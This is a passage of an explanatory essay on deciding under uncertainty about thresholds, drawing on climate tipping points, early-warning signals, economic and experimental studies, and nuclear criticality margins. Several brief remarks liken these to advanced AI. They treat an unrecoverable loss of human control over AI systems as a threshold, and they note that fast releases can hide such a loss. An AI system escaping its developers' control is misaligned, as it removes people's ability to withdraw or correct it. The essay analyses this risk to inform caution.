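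A single event can also produce misleading warning signals. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which includes the huge eruption of the Samalas volcano in 1257. Autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%. At the significance level they used, chance alone should produce a signal in about 5% of places if each place were independent. But neighbouring places have similar weather, so false signals come in large patches. After allowing for this, they calculated that signals would have to cover about 30% of the surface to be significant in a period with such an eruption, compared with 13% in a quiet one.

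Their main recommendation is to stop treating a significant trend as the probability of tipping. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a tipping point is approaching once a signal has appeared:

odds after the signal = [P(signal if tipping is near) / P(signal if it is not)] × odds before the signal

They illustrate this with a trend that would count as significant at the 5% level. A trend of that size was about five times as likely in the version of their AMOC model that did not tip as in the version that did, which gives a likelihood ratio for tipping of 0.191. If experts had already thought that tipping was half as likely as no tipping, the odds would be 0.191 × 0.5 = 0.0955, a probability of 8.7%. Someone who misread the significance test might have put it above 95%. The numbers are arbitrary and don't describe the real AMOC, but they show how a significant signal can lower the probability of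 tipping.

Rietkerk and colleagues also want researchers to include changes in data coverage in their tests, use physical knowledge to choose settings such as the length of the data window, and develop more indicators based on mechanisms. They add that even a low probability of tipping can justify an alarm if the consequences would be severe enough.

This advice leads to what Lohmann calls a "catch-22". Researchers need a detailed model of the system to find out whether an early-warning signal means a major collapse or a minor rearrangement, but the signals were attractive because they seemed to work without one.

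### Records chosen because the system collapsed

Many tests of warning signals use past collapses. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, examined three records of abrupt changes at the end of the last ice age and three models in which they forced the Atlantic circulation to collapse. They found robust signals before the sudden warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold period, about 11,700 years ago. Because a transition took place in all six cases, tests like this can show how often transitions come without warning, but not how often warnings are false.

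In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems under constant conditions and kept only the records of those that tipped by chance. The usual indicators gave warnings in these records more often than they should have, although the systems had not been approaching a threshold.

The ball and valley help explain why. To leave a valley that is not changing, the ball has to wander up the slope and over the ridge. The slope flattens near the top, so the ball's last movements before escaping tend to be large and slow, which looks like critical slowing down. Someone who sees only the balls that escaped will keep finding this pattern, but would learn from the many that stayed that it predicts very little. Experiments with many copies, such as the yeast tests, avoid this error because the researchers also see the populations that survive.

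Better selection would not remove every false alarm. Lohmann describes climate simulations that start from almost the same conditions, but only some of them tip. Both groups would show the same warning signals, so no indicator of this kind could tell them apart.

As in the laser experiment, a warning can come too late when conditions change quickly. In 10,000 simulations of a rapidly forced system, Lohmann found that variance and autocorrelation rose most sharply after the system had passed its tipping point. The rise was much weaker when he estimated it from single records, which are all that exist for the real climate.

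### What deep learning adds

Neural networks can learn from the whole shape of a record instead of one or two statistics. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a network on records simulated from randomly generated equations. The network could detect an approaching transition and classify its type, which helps researchers choose how to extrapolate the recovery rate to a threshold.

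Later work has tried to estimate where the threshold is. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, trained a network on simulated systems and tested it on systems that were not in the training data. Its average relative error was about 9% on records from ecological and climate models, and about 4% on records from an experiment in which growing light stress made cyanobacteria collapse. However, the network needs a record of the control parameter as well as of the system, and researchers do not know exactly what the control parameter is for the AMOC. The test systems also all had a tipping point, so the results do not show how the network would perform on a system without one.

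In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) did include such cases. They trained networks to recognise flickering, in which noise throws a system back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one. The training set had 2,000 simulated records with flickering and 2,000 without. They then tested the networks on six unfamiliar systems, simulated 300 times with flickering and 300 times with only a temporary increase in noise. In most of the systems, variance was little better than chance at telling these apart, while the networks did much better in all six.

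The networks detected flickering in three of five real records: the body temperatures of two dormice entering hibernation and a sediment record of the drying of North-East Africa thousands of years ago. They missed it in two other dormice. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues suspect that the training data lacked the widely spaced temperature spikes found in those two animals. With only five records, the miss rate of two in five is very uncertain, and because all five contained flickering, they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

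A neural network needs thousands of labelled examples to learn which patterns precede tipping and which do not. Scientists have observed far too few collapses of ice sheets or ocean circulations to supply them, so almost all the examples have to come from simulations. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* notes that these methods succeed on artificial data but researchers have scarcely tested them on real data. *Global Tipping Points* (2023), a report on the science and governance of tipping points, suggests training networks on models of particular climate systems and says such networks might eventually predict critical thresholds. However, the models disagree about whether the AMOC can collapse, and a network trained on them would inherit that disagreement.

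### Detecting a loss of resilience

Some findings survive these criticisms. Ben-Yami and colleagues distinguish estimating a tipping date from detecting that a system has become less stable. Detection is easier because it does not depend on the system having a tipping point or on the past trend continuing. In earlier work, Ben-Yami and others carried the uncertainty in the temperature data through an analysis of several AMOC fingerprints. The recovery rate still moved significantly toward zero, but the estimated tipping dates ranged from 2050 to never.

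Even detection depends on careful handling of the data. When Morr and colleagues corrected how the Ditlevsens had averaged the gyre temperatures and treated areas of sea ice, the fingerprint no longer passed the Ditlevsens' test for raised variance and autocorrelation. In the simulations from the cubic equation, 75% of the records passed that test even though there was no tipping point ahead. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of a coming collapse, even if the system has become less stable.

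The absence of a warning signal does not mean the AMOC is safe either. Lohmann reports that in several models, the AMOC's strength shows no early-warning signal before the circulation collapses. There is some evidence that the AMOC has lost resilience, but the records are not enough to determine when it might tip or how much more warming it could withstand.

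## How do people decide about a threshold they cannot locate?

Governments have to decide how much warming to allow without knowing at what temperature the AMOC or an ice sheet would tip. Climate scientists give each threshold as a range. Economists have worked out what a careful planner would do with such a range, and experimenters have tested how groups of people respond to one.

### Thresholds as ranges

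The best-known set of ranges comes from Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. They reviewed evidence from past climates, observations and models for 16 possible tipping points. For each they gave a minimum, central and maximum estimate of the global warming, measured from pre-industrial temperatures, that would trigger it. Three of them show how much the ranges differ:

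| System | Minimum | Central | Maximum | Confidence in the threshold | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-latitude coral reefs | 1.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.0 °C | High | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8 °C | 1.5 °C | 3.0 °C | High | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| AMOC | 1.4 °C | 4.0 °C | 8.0 °C | Low | 50 years (15–300) |

Armstrong McKay and colleagues call tipping possible when warming passes the minimum of a tipping point's estimated range, and likely when it passes the central estimate. When they wrote, the world had warmed by about 1.1 °C, which was already within the ranges for five tipping points. Between 1.5 °C and 2 °C, six tipping points become likely and four more become possible.

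These ranges combine published estimates with expert judgement, so they are not confidence intervals and do not give the probability that Greenland, say, would tip at 2 °C. Three models of the Greenland ice sheet gave thresholds of 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7 °C, while a fourth, which coupled the ice to the atmosphere, showed no threshold for collapse. The low end of the AMOC range matches three runs of a single climate model, in which the circulation collapsed at 1.4 to 1.9 °C. In most comparable models, it only declined gradually.

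More research does not always narrow a range. A 2008 assessment put the AMOC threshold between 3.5 and 5.5 °C, and 14 years later the range was more than three times as wide. The range for the West Antarctic ice sheet moved from 3.5–5.5 °C to 1–3 °C, with no overlap between the two. Arctic summer sea ice is no longer on the list, because it seems to shrink in proportion to emissions, without a threshold.

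A range of temperatures also leaves out other conditions. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Amazon rainforest's stability depends on at least four conditions, including temperature, rainfall, dry-season intensity and deforestation. Its threshold is therefore a surface in four dimensions, and the critical value of any one condition depends on the other three. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold at 3.5 °C if deforestation is ignored, but people have already cleared about 17% of the forest. The same study cites early estimates that 40% deforestation alone would cause widespread dieback, but that warming might lower this to 20–25%.

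### Limits at the cautious end

One way to turn a range into a limit is to stay below the whole range. The planetary boundaries framework, which Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* dates to 2009, uses this approach to set limits on nine kinds of human pressure on the Earth. For carbon dioxide, the framework's estimate of the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets is somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, and its boundary is 350.

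People can apply this rule without probabilities, as long as they agree on where the uncertain zone begins. It makes sense when crossing the threshold would be disastrous and the losses from staying out of the zone are bearable. But if the true threshold is at 500, the rule forbids much that would have been safe.

A boundary set this way is also less useful to people already in the zone. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023), in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, found that humanity had crossed most of the boundaries, including the one for climate change. Crossing such a boundary does not mean crossing a threshold, but the boundary alone does not show how much the risk grows with each further step.

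People easily confuse policy benchmarks with properties of the climate. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord referred to a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. That number was a policy goal, and no known part of the climate changes state at exactly 2 °C. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that talk of tipping points encourages this confusion. Four of the central estimates by Armstrong McKay and colleagues add to it because they are 1.5 °C, the same as the more ambitious goal of the Paris Agreement.

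Kopp and colleagues also argue that tipping points are too uncertain, and seem too abstract, to prompt action or be a basis for policy goals. They think the term covers very different kinds of change and conveys urgency without showing what to do. Editorial writers at the journal Nature had already warned in 2006 that a focus on tipping points could lead to fatalism, according to Rutgers' *The concept may be confusing the public and inhibiting action, researchers say*.

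Abrams and colleagues accept that people overuse the term "tipping point", and would reserve it for changes that involve self-reinforcing feedbacks, have a threshold, and persist after the original push ends. This definition answers the complaint about vagueness but not the one about policy, since a well-defined threshold can still be impossible to locate.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

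People who set a limit at the cautious end treat every crossing of the threshold as irreversible. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can be too strict. When conditions pass a threshold, the system's old stable state disappears, but the system takes time to move away from it. If conditions return quickly enough, that state reappears before the system has moved too far to settle back into it.

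The equation from earlier, dx/dt = m − x², shows how quickly. Here m is the remaining distance to the threshold, so it is negative during an overshoot. Suppose m dips below zero and comes back along a parabola:

m = κt² − μ

The overshoot is deepest at t = 0, where its depth is μ, and κ sets how sharply conditions turn around. The time spent past the threshold, t_e, is 2√(μ/κ). Now consider the path x = −√κ·t. Long before the overshoot it runs close to the valley floor, and long afterwards it runs close to the ridge, so it separates the paths that recover from those that tip. Putting it into the equation gives −√κ on the left and −μ on the right. The borderline case therefore occurs when μ = √κ, which makes t_e equal to 2/√μ. The system recovers if

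μ · t_e² < 4

Ritchie and colleagues express the same condition in terms that researchers can estimate:

χ < 16τ²/t_e²

Here χ is the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which conditions finally settle, and τ is the system's recovery time at that final level. Doubling the time past the threshold reduces the largest safe overshoot to a quarter.

They assumed that the AMOC tips at 4 °C and that warming eventually settles at 1.5 °C, a distance of 2.5 °C. An overshoot of 1 °C then gives χ = 0.4 and is safe for up to 6.3 recovery times, while an overshoot of 2 °C is safe for up to 4.5. In a simple model of the circulation, they compared a 1 °C overshoot in which warming took about 3,500 years to settle with a 2 °C overshoot in which it took 1,150. The flow fell from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres a second and never recovered after the smaller, slower overshoot,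 but it weakened only temporarily after the larger, faster one.

The same comparison gives a different result for systems that tip quickly. In models by Ritchie and colleagues, ice caps and the AMOC survive an overshoot lasting centuries, but the Amazon rainforest and the Indian monsoon survive only one lasting decades or years. They ran two scenarios for an ice cap with a threshold of 2 °C and a forest with a higher one. The ice cap was lost and the forest survived when warming peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle, but the reverse happened when it peaked at 5 °C and took 120 years.

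These models are deliberately simple, and the researchers chose their thresholds, so the results show that a safe overshoot is possible but not how large a real one could be. Steven Lade, who also studies tipping points, told Mongabay in *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that people could misread the paper as permission to wait a century or more. Peter Cox, who co-wrote the paper, concluded instead that slowing and reversing warming is always worthwhile, even after it has passed a threshold.

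An overshoot is survivable only while someone can still lower the control parameter. The unrecoverable threshold for AI is by definition the point after which no one can. A brief overshoot of an earlier, dangerous level of capability might be survivable if people could withdraw or restrict the systems in time.

### What safe steps teach

People who have moved toward a threshold for years without harm often take this as evidence that the next step is safe. Whether those years are evidence of safety depends on what they believed about the threshold at the start.

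Let F(s) be the probability, judged before taking any steps, that the threshold lies below s. If every step up to a has been safe, the hazard rate of a further step from a to b is

h = [F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)]

The numerator is the probability that the threshold lies within the new step. The denominator is the probability that it was not in any earlier step.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (a uniform prior). For someone who has reached point a without crossing it, a further step of 0.1 has a hazard, or chance of crossing, of 0.1/(1 − a). The hazard is 10% at the start and rises as the remaining range shrinks, to 20% at 0.5, 50% at 0.8 and 100% at 0.9.

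With an exponential prior, the probability that the threshold lies beyond s shrinks by the same factor with each step, so the hazard stays the same however many steps have been safe. With a heavy-tailed prior, much of the probability lies at very distant values. Each safe step makes it more plausible that the threshold is one of these, so the hazard falls. The table compares the three priors, using a heavy-tailed prior in which the probability that the threshold lies beyond s is 0.9/(0.9 + s). All three start with a hazard of 10%.

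| Safe so far up to | Uniform | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 10% | 5.6% |

Three people who agreed about the risk of the first step and watched the same eight safe steps would now give estimates for the next step that differ by up to a factor of nine. The eight safe steps are some evidence about who is right, since they had a probability of 20% under the uniform prior, 43% under the exponential one and 53% under the heavy-tailed one. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three priors should now lean toward the heavy-tailed one, but their estimate of the risk of the next step would still have risen from 10% to about 15%.

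There may also be no threshold. Suppose someone gives this a probability of one half and otherwise holds the uniform prior. The first step has a hazard of 5%. After safe steps up to 0.8, the probability that there is no threshold has risen to 83%, but the hazard of the next step has also risen, to 8.3%. A person can therefore grow more confident that no threshold exists while each step becomes more dangerous. With AI, both the existence and the position of a threshold are uncertain, so people cannot tell from a long record of safe models how dangerous the next one is unless they can also defend a prior.

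*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) builds this kind of learning into an economic model of climate policy. The model's planner chooses a carbon tax each year, knowing that any new temperature might be the threshold, and learns from each year that passes without tipping. The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5 °C.

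An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), describes a planner who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27 °C. At the start, with warming of about 0.7 °C, another tenth of a degree has about a 3% chance of crossing the threshold. At 3 °C, the chance would be about 8%. Tipping either makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide or weakens the forests and oceans that absorb it. In the most severe cases, the best tax for 2015 rises from about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide to about $14.

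Making the planner less certain about the threshold does not always lead to more caution. When Lemoine and Traeger raised the upper limit of the range of possible thresholds from 4.27 °C toward 9 °C, the best policy moved closer to one that ignored tipping. This happened because the same probability was spread over more degrees, leaving less for each one. Lowering the limit to 3 °C raised the 2015 carbon tax to as much as $16.50 and held peak warming to just above 2.5 °C. A planetary boundary would not change in either case, because it depends only on the low end of the range.

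A planner who could control temperature directly would often do best to stop at the highest level already shown to be safe and stay there. But temperature keeps rising for some time after emissions fall, so in the full model it peaks only once the concentration of carbon dioxide is already dropping. A planner who wants to stop at a given temperature therefore has to start cutting emissions well before reaching it.

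### When the damage comes later

Lemoine and Traeger assume that the planner finds out at once whether a step has crossed the threshold, which is wrong for many thresholds. An ice sheet can take thousands of years to melt, and nobody can rule out that the Greenland ice sheet passed its threshold decades ago.

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) distinguish crossing a threshold, which triggers a catastrophe, from the catastrophe's arrival after a random delay. Most earlier models combined the two events. The planner sees nothing until the catastrophe arrives. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes some time before the ice breaks. They use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived.

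If a crossing took place t years ago and the average delay is d years, the chance that its damage has not yet arrived is exp(−t/d), using the type of delay that Liski and Salanié assume. To find the legacy L, multiply the prior probability of each past step by this factor and add up the results. Call the sum A. Then

L = A / (A + 1 − F)

where F is the prior probability that the threshold lies below the highest level reached so far. The term 1 − F covers the possibility that nobody has crossed it.

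Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, people take a step of 0.1 each year, and the average delay is five years. After five steps with no catastrophe, the probability that the threshold lay in each step is as follows:

| Step | Before any steps | Just after the fifth step | After waiting five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Second | 10% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Third | 10% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
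| Fourth | 10% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Fifth | 10% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| All five (the legacy) | 50% | 41% | 20% |

If catastrophe followed a crossing without delay, the legacy would be zero. Here, the four years from the first step to the fifth passed without a catastrophe, but that reduced the legacy only from 50% to 41%. The probability that the first step crossed the threshold is now about half what it was at the start. The fifth step has had no time to show its effects. Its probability has risen slightly because the others' have fallen, and it will fall only if more time passes without a catastrophe.

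Speed matters as well as distance. The legacy just after the fifth step would be 24% if people took one step every five years, but 50% if they took all five at once. Similarly, if AI developers release more capable systems faster than a loss of control would become visible, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the latest systems are safe.

The delay also changes the hazard of the next step. Someone who knew that the first five steps were safe would put the chance that the sixth triggers the catastrophe at 20%. With the delay, that chance is only 11.8%, because there is a 41% chance that an earlier step has already triggered it.

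Liski and Salanié show that this can make a planner either bolder or more careful. A planner who goes a little further risks triggering a catastrophe, if none is on its way, and may make one worse if it is. In the case where the best path rises and then stops, it stops where

gain from going further = w · [(1 − L) · h · D + L · D′]

Here D is the damage if the catastrophe arrives at the current level, D′ is how much that damage grows with each further unit, and h is the hazard per unit if no crossing has occurred. The factor w is less than 1 because the damage lies in the future.

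If the damage is about the same at any level, D′ is close to zero. A larger legacy then makes going further more attractive, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits before the disaster. Liski and Salanié call this response fatalism, and it is rational in their model.

If the damage grows steeply with the level, retreating is worthwhile even after a crossing, as it is for a skater who hears a crack and heads for the shore. The best policy can then be to pull back sharply and wait. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks, and the planner resumes the advance. In their pandemic example, the planner first imposes a strict lockdown, then lets infections rise to the earlier level or beyond. Resuming is consistent with the earlier caution because waiting has provided new information.

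Tankov (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model where people can detect the crossing of a climate tipping point only through noisy measurements. The best climate policy in the model alternates between strong and weak periods, depending on how likely a crossing seems.

To get these results, Liski and Salanié assume that the hazard never falls as the level rises, which rules out heavy-tailed priors. They also assume that a catastrophe is inevitable once triggered, so the decision-maker can limit the harm but not prevent the catastrophe. For slow systems, the overshoot results suggest that a quick enough retreat could sometimes prevent it, which would strengthen the case for pulling back early.

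### Cooperation under uncertainty

All these models have a single planner. In reality, many countries or companies decide for themselves, and each gains from going further while sharing the risk with everyone else.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) argued that a known threshold can solve this problem. If a small shortfall would bring disaster on everyone, no country wants to be the one that causes it, so the threat of disaster enforces the agreement. An uncertain threshold removes this pressure, because a slightly smaller effort makes disaster only slightly more likely.

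Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people decide about an uncertain threshold with 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15. Before choosing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

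Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. In the first, the group needed 150 chips. In the second, it still needed 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked it after everyone had contributed. In the fourth, both the loss and the number needed were uncertain.

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the two failures, one player gave far less than they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four reduced its probability only to between 80% and 93%. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

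The payoffs explain the result. If the threshold is known to be 150 and each player is due to give 15 chips, keeping one back saves a player €1 but costs that player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the group does best to give 200 chips, which removes all risk. But keeping one chip back still saves a player €1, and it now raises the probability of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs that player €0.15, plus €0.05 for the missing chip. The other nine players bear most of the harm, and if everyone reasons this way, the group gives far too little. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

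Talking did not help much. In the third version, players on average proposed a group target of 166 chips, pledged a total of 158, and gave 77. Only 18% gave as much as they had pledged, compared with 98% when the threshold and the loss were both known. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in climate negotiations, where countries agree on a goal and then pledge less than it requires.

The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty cooperation can withstand. If the threshold lies within a range R chips wide, each missing chip raises the probability of the loss by 1/R. A player will give the last expensive chip if the expected loss it prevents, €15/R, is at least €0.95, which is the chip's cost minus the €0.05 it returns. The range can therefore be no wider than about 15.8 chips.

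Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with five ranges, all centred on 150, and again ten groups of ten for each:

| Threshold | Width | Groups that removed all risk | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
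| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The change occurs where the theory predicts. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that did not remove all the risk still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 version, every group suffered the loss. The figures in the first and last rows match those from 2012 and may come from the same groups, but the three middle rows are new evidence.

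This limits what better forecasts can achieve. Every group still failed when the range was 20 chips wide instead of 100. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that early-warning signals might help if they narrow the range enough, but that the signals may be wrong or come too late. The disputed dates for an AMOC collapse are not nearly precise enough.

The dividing line, however, rises in proportion to the loss. With a range of 100 chips, the theory predicts that groups could cooperate if each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15. An unrecoverable loss of control over AI would be an enormous loss for everyone, so cooperation might be possible despite a very wide range. But each party would have to believe that the threshold existed and that its own restraint made a real difference to the risk.

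Other experiments have confirmed that an uncertain threshold makes cooperation harder. The effect was especially severe when players did not know the probabilities, which is closer to the situation with AI than known odds are. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) used a game to compare "dangerous" climate change, which has a threshold, with "gradual" change, which does not. Players contributed more when there was an uncertain threshold than when there was none, though often not enough to avoid crossing it. This partly answers Kopp and colleagues, because it suggests that talk of tipping points may increase effort even though it does not produce enough.

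The players were students who risked small sums, had equal resources and made one real decision after several practice rounds. Countries and companies differ in wealth and power, decide repeatedly, and can watch and punish one another. Repeated dealings could make cooperation easier, while unequal gains from continuing could make it harder. In both experiments, players with an uncertain threshold also gave some money, although the theory predicts that self-interested players would give nothing. The contrast between known and uncertain thresholds is more reliable than the exact success rates.

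Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements with built-in penalties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was in each country's interest as long as enough others joined. Common technical standards can have a similar effect, as they did for oil tankers under the treaty limiting their pollution. A joint limit on AI capability, like those some developers have proposed, would face the same problem if nobody knew where the danger begins. Fear of the threshold would probably not be enough to keep the parties within the limit, and they would need some way to penalize exceeding it.

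## How do nuclear engineers keep a margin below criticality?

The nuclear threshold is always k = 1, but engineers have to calculate k for a particular tank or stack of fuel before anyone builds or fills it, and the calculation may be wrong. They therefore set a limit below 1 and keep the calculated k under it.

American law requires a margin below criticality at plants that enrich uranium or make nuclear fuel. Every process must be subcritical "under normal and credible abnormal conditions", with a margin approved by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006) explains how NRC reviewers should judge that margin.

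### The sum behind the limit

Engineers calculate k with computer codes that model how neutrons behave in a piece of equipment. The codes rely on measured cross sections, which express how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron, scatter it or split. To find out how accurate a code is, engineers run it on benchmark experiments, arrangements that researchers have actually brought to k = 1 (the next section describes how). Since the true k is known, the code's error, or bias, is easy to work out:

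bias = calculated k − true k

Suppose a code gives an average of 0.995 for a set of benchmark experiments. Its bias is −0.005, and an arrangement that it puts at 0.995 is probably critical. The limit for new equipment is then

1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.050 = 0.935

The first subtraction corrects for the bias. The 0.010 allows for uncertainty in the bias, because the experiments contain measurement errors, the code models some of them more accurately than others, and the new equipment may differ from all of them. The NRC generally accepts an allowance that gives 95% confidence that 95% of future calculations for critical systems will exceed the limit. The final 0.050 is the administrative margin.

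If the code overestimates k, the NRC does not let engineers raise the limit to match. Doing so would relax a safety rule because of an error they might not understand.

The calculation for the new equipment has its own uncertainty, which engineers add to the result before comparing it with the limit. ANSI/ANS-8.17, one of a series of American standards on criticality safety, gives the full rule:

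k_s + Δk_s ≤ k_c − Δk_c − Δk_m

Here k_s is the calculated value for the new equipment and k_c is the average calculated value for the benchmark experiments. Δk_s and Δk_c are their uncertainties, and Δk_m is the administrative margin. With the numbers above and an uncertainty of 0.006, a tank calculated at 0.925 comes to 0.931 and passes, while one calculated at 0.930 comes to 0.936 and fails. The standard lists six sources of uncertainty for Δk_s and six for Δk_c, including manufacturing tolerances for the equipment and measurement errors in the experiments.

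A bias measured on one kind of material may not hold for another. The NRC therefore expects the experiments to include every material that noticeably affects k in the plant. If engineers have to extrapolate more than 10% beyond the range of the experiments, they should add more experiments. Reviewers should also be concerned if engineers have discarded more than 1–2% of the experiments as outliers, since an odd result may come from a weakness in the code.

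### Why a margin remains after the known errors

The administrative margin covers errors that nobody has identified or can measure. Once engineers can name an error and estimate its size, they can include it in one of the other terms.

Past errors suggest how large the unidentified ones might be. Users have occasionally found mistakes in the codes that changed the calculated k by 1–2%, including one in 2005 in the way a code modelled geometry. Until someone found that mistake, no engineer could have allowed for it specifically. Cross sections are also uncertain by about 1–2%. For these reasons, the NRC does not accept an administrative margin below 0.02 even in the best conditions.

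The usual margin of 0.05 is largely a matter of custom. The NRC has generally accepted it without detailed justification for plants that handle low-enriched uranium, but has approved quite different margins at different plants. Some companies tried to justify their margin by comparing two statistical methods. The NRC rejected this argument because the comparison covers only errors that one of the methods already includes. The NRC acknowledges that a smaller margin raises the chance that a process calculated to be subcritical is actually critical, but says this chance cannot generally be quantified, so reviewers have to use their judgement.

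A margin also costs money, because it limits how much material a plant can store and process, so companies have asked for smaller ones. Faster computers have also allowed them to replace cautious assumptions with realistic ones. Engineers used to ignore steel that absorbs neutrons, for example, or assume that a solution was at its most dangerous concentration. Such assumptions typically add at least several percent to the calculated k. If they add 0.04 and the administrative margin is 0.05, the real distance from criticality is at least 0.09. A company that switches to a fully realistic model could lose almost half of this distance while its administrative margin stays at 0.05. The NRC therefore tells reviewers to consider the administrative margin together with the caution built into the model.

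Engineers need more margin where there are few benchmark experiments. The NRC's *Criticality Benchmarks Greater than 5% Enrichment* describes software that measures how closely the available experiments resemble a planned use. This measurement helps designers choose a margin large enough to make up for the missing experiments.

### Requiring two failures

A system with a low k can still become critical if conditions change. The NRC gives the example of a vessel of uranium oxide powder, which is far below criticality when dry but may become critical if water gets in. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. By contrast, natural uranium in ordinary water can have a k close to 1 but never above it. The administrative margin protects against errors in calculating k, and plants need other safeguards to keep water out of the powder.

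Engineers choose these safeguards using the double contingency principle, under which an accident should require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions" (ANSI/ANS-8.1, quoted by the US Department of Energy [DOE], 2007). American regulations require designs to follow this principle (reproduced by FindLaw). According to NRC guidance, this requirement applies to new facilities and processes, and separate requirements are to keep processes subcritical and to make accidents with severe consequences highly unlikely.

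Suppose a water leak and an overfilled vessel each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, and an accident requires both. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 10,000. But if a single mistake by a worker would cause both, the chance could be close to 1 in 100, and the second safeguard would add almost no protection.

Under DOE's interpretation, a process in which a criticality accident is credible does not meet the double contingency principle if it relies on controlling a single quantity, such as mass.

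### Shapes that cannot go critical

The shape of a vessel can keep its contents subcritical without anyone reading an instrument or following an instruction. A neutron that escapes through the surface cannot cause another fission, and a narrow cylinder or thin slab has a large surface area for its volume. Engineers can make a vessel so narrow that too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to sustain itself, even when the vessel is full of the fissile solution it was designed to hold.

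Reconstructions of past accidents in *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) show that a pool of solution one fifth as deep as it is wide needs about 3.5 times as much fissile material to become critical as a sphere of the same solution.

But shapes can change. A fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, collected waste solution in two flat tanks, each designed to be 100 mm thick. The plant had approval to use them for uranium enriched to at most 36%, but later switched to 90% without consulting the regulator. Over the years the tanks bulged to as much as 132 mm, and a crust containing uranium built up inside them. Because the tanks supposedly had a safe shape, the plant did not measure how much uranium was in the solution.

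On 15 May 1997, a chain reaction began in the tanks. It restarted five times over the next 26 hours, even though staff had pumped in a boron solution to absorb neutrons. Nobody received a significant dose. The design calculations had put the minimum critical mass above 100 kg of uranium-235, but the tanks contained only about 17 kg. Because staff trusted the tanks' shape to keep them safe, they weren't taking the measurements that might have revealed the problem.

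### The accident record

McLaughlin and colleagues, American and Russian specialists at Los Alamos and in Obninsk, described 60 criticality accidents. Thirty-eight happened in research reactors or in experiments where people approached criticality on purpose. The other 22 happened in processing plants, where criticality should never occur. Thirteen of those were in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. The 22 plant accidents killed nine people.

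All but one of the plant accidents involved solutions or slurries, which can collect in unexpected places and take the shape of any vessel they enter. None happened during storage or transport, where conditions change less.

McLaughlin and colleagues found that human actions were the dominant cause of all 22 accidents, though each had several causes. At the Mayak plant in the Soviet Union in 1953, operators moved plutonium solution into a vessel that the log listed as empty. The vessel ended up holding 842 g of plutonium, although the limit was 500 g. In Tomsk in 1978, a worker under pressure to finish quickly asked a colleague to help, which was against the rules. The two lost track of each other's work and put four plutonium ingots in a container meant for one. The first worker lost both arms up to the elbows.

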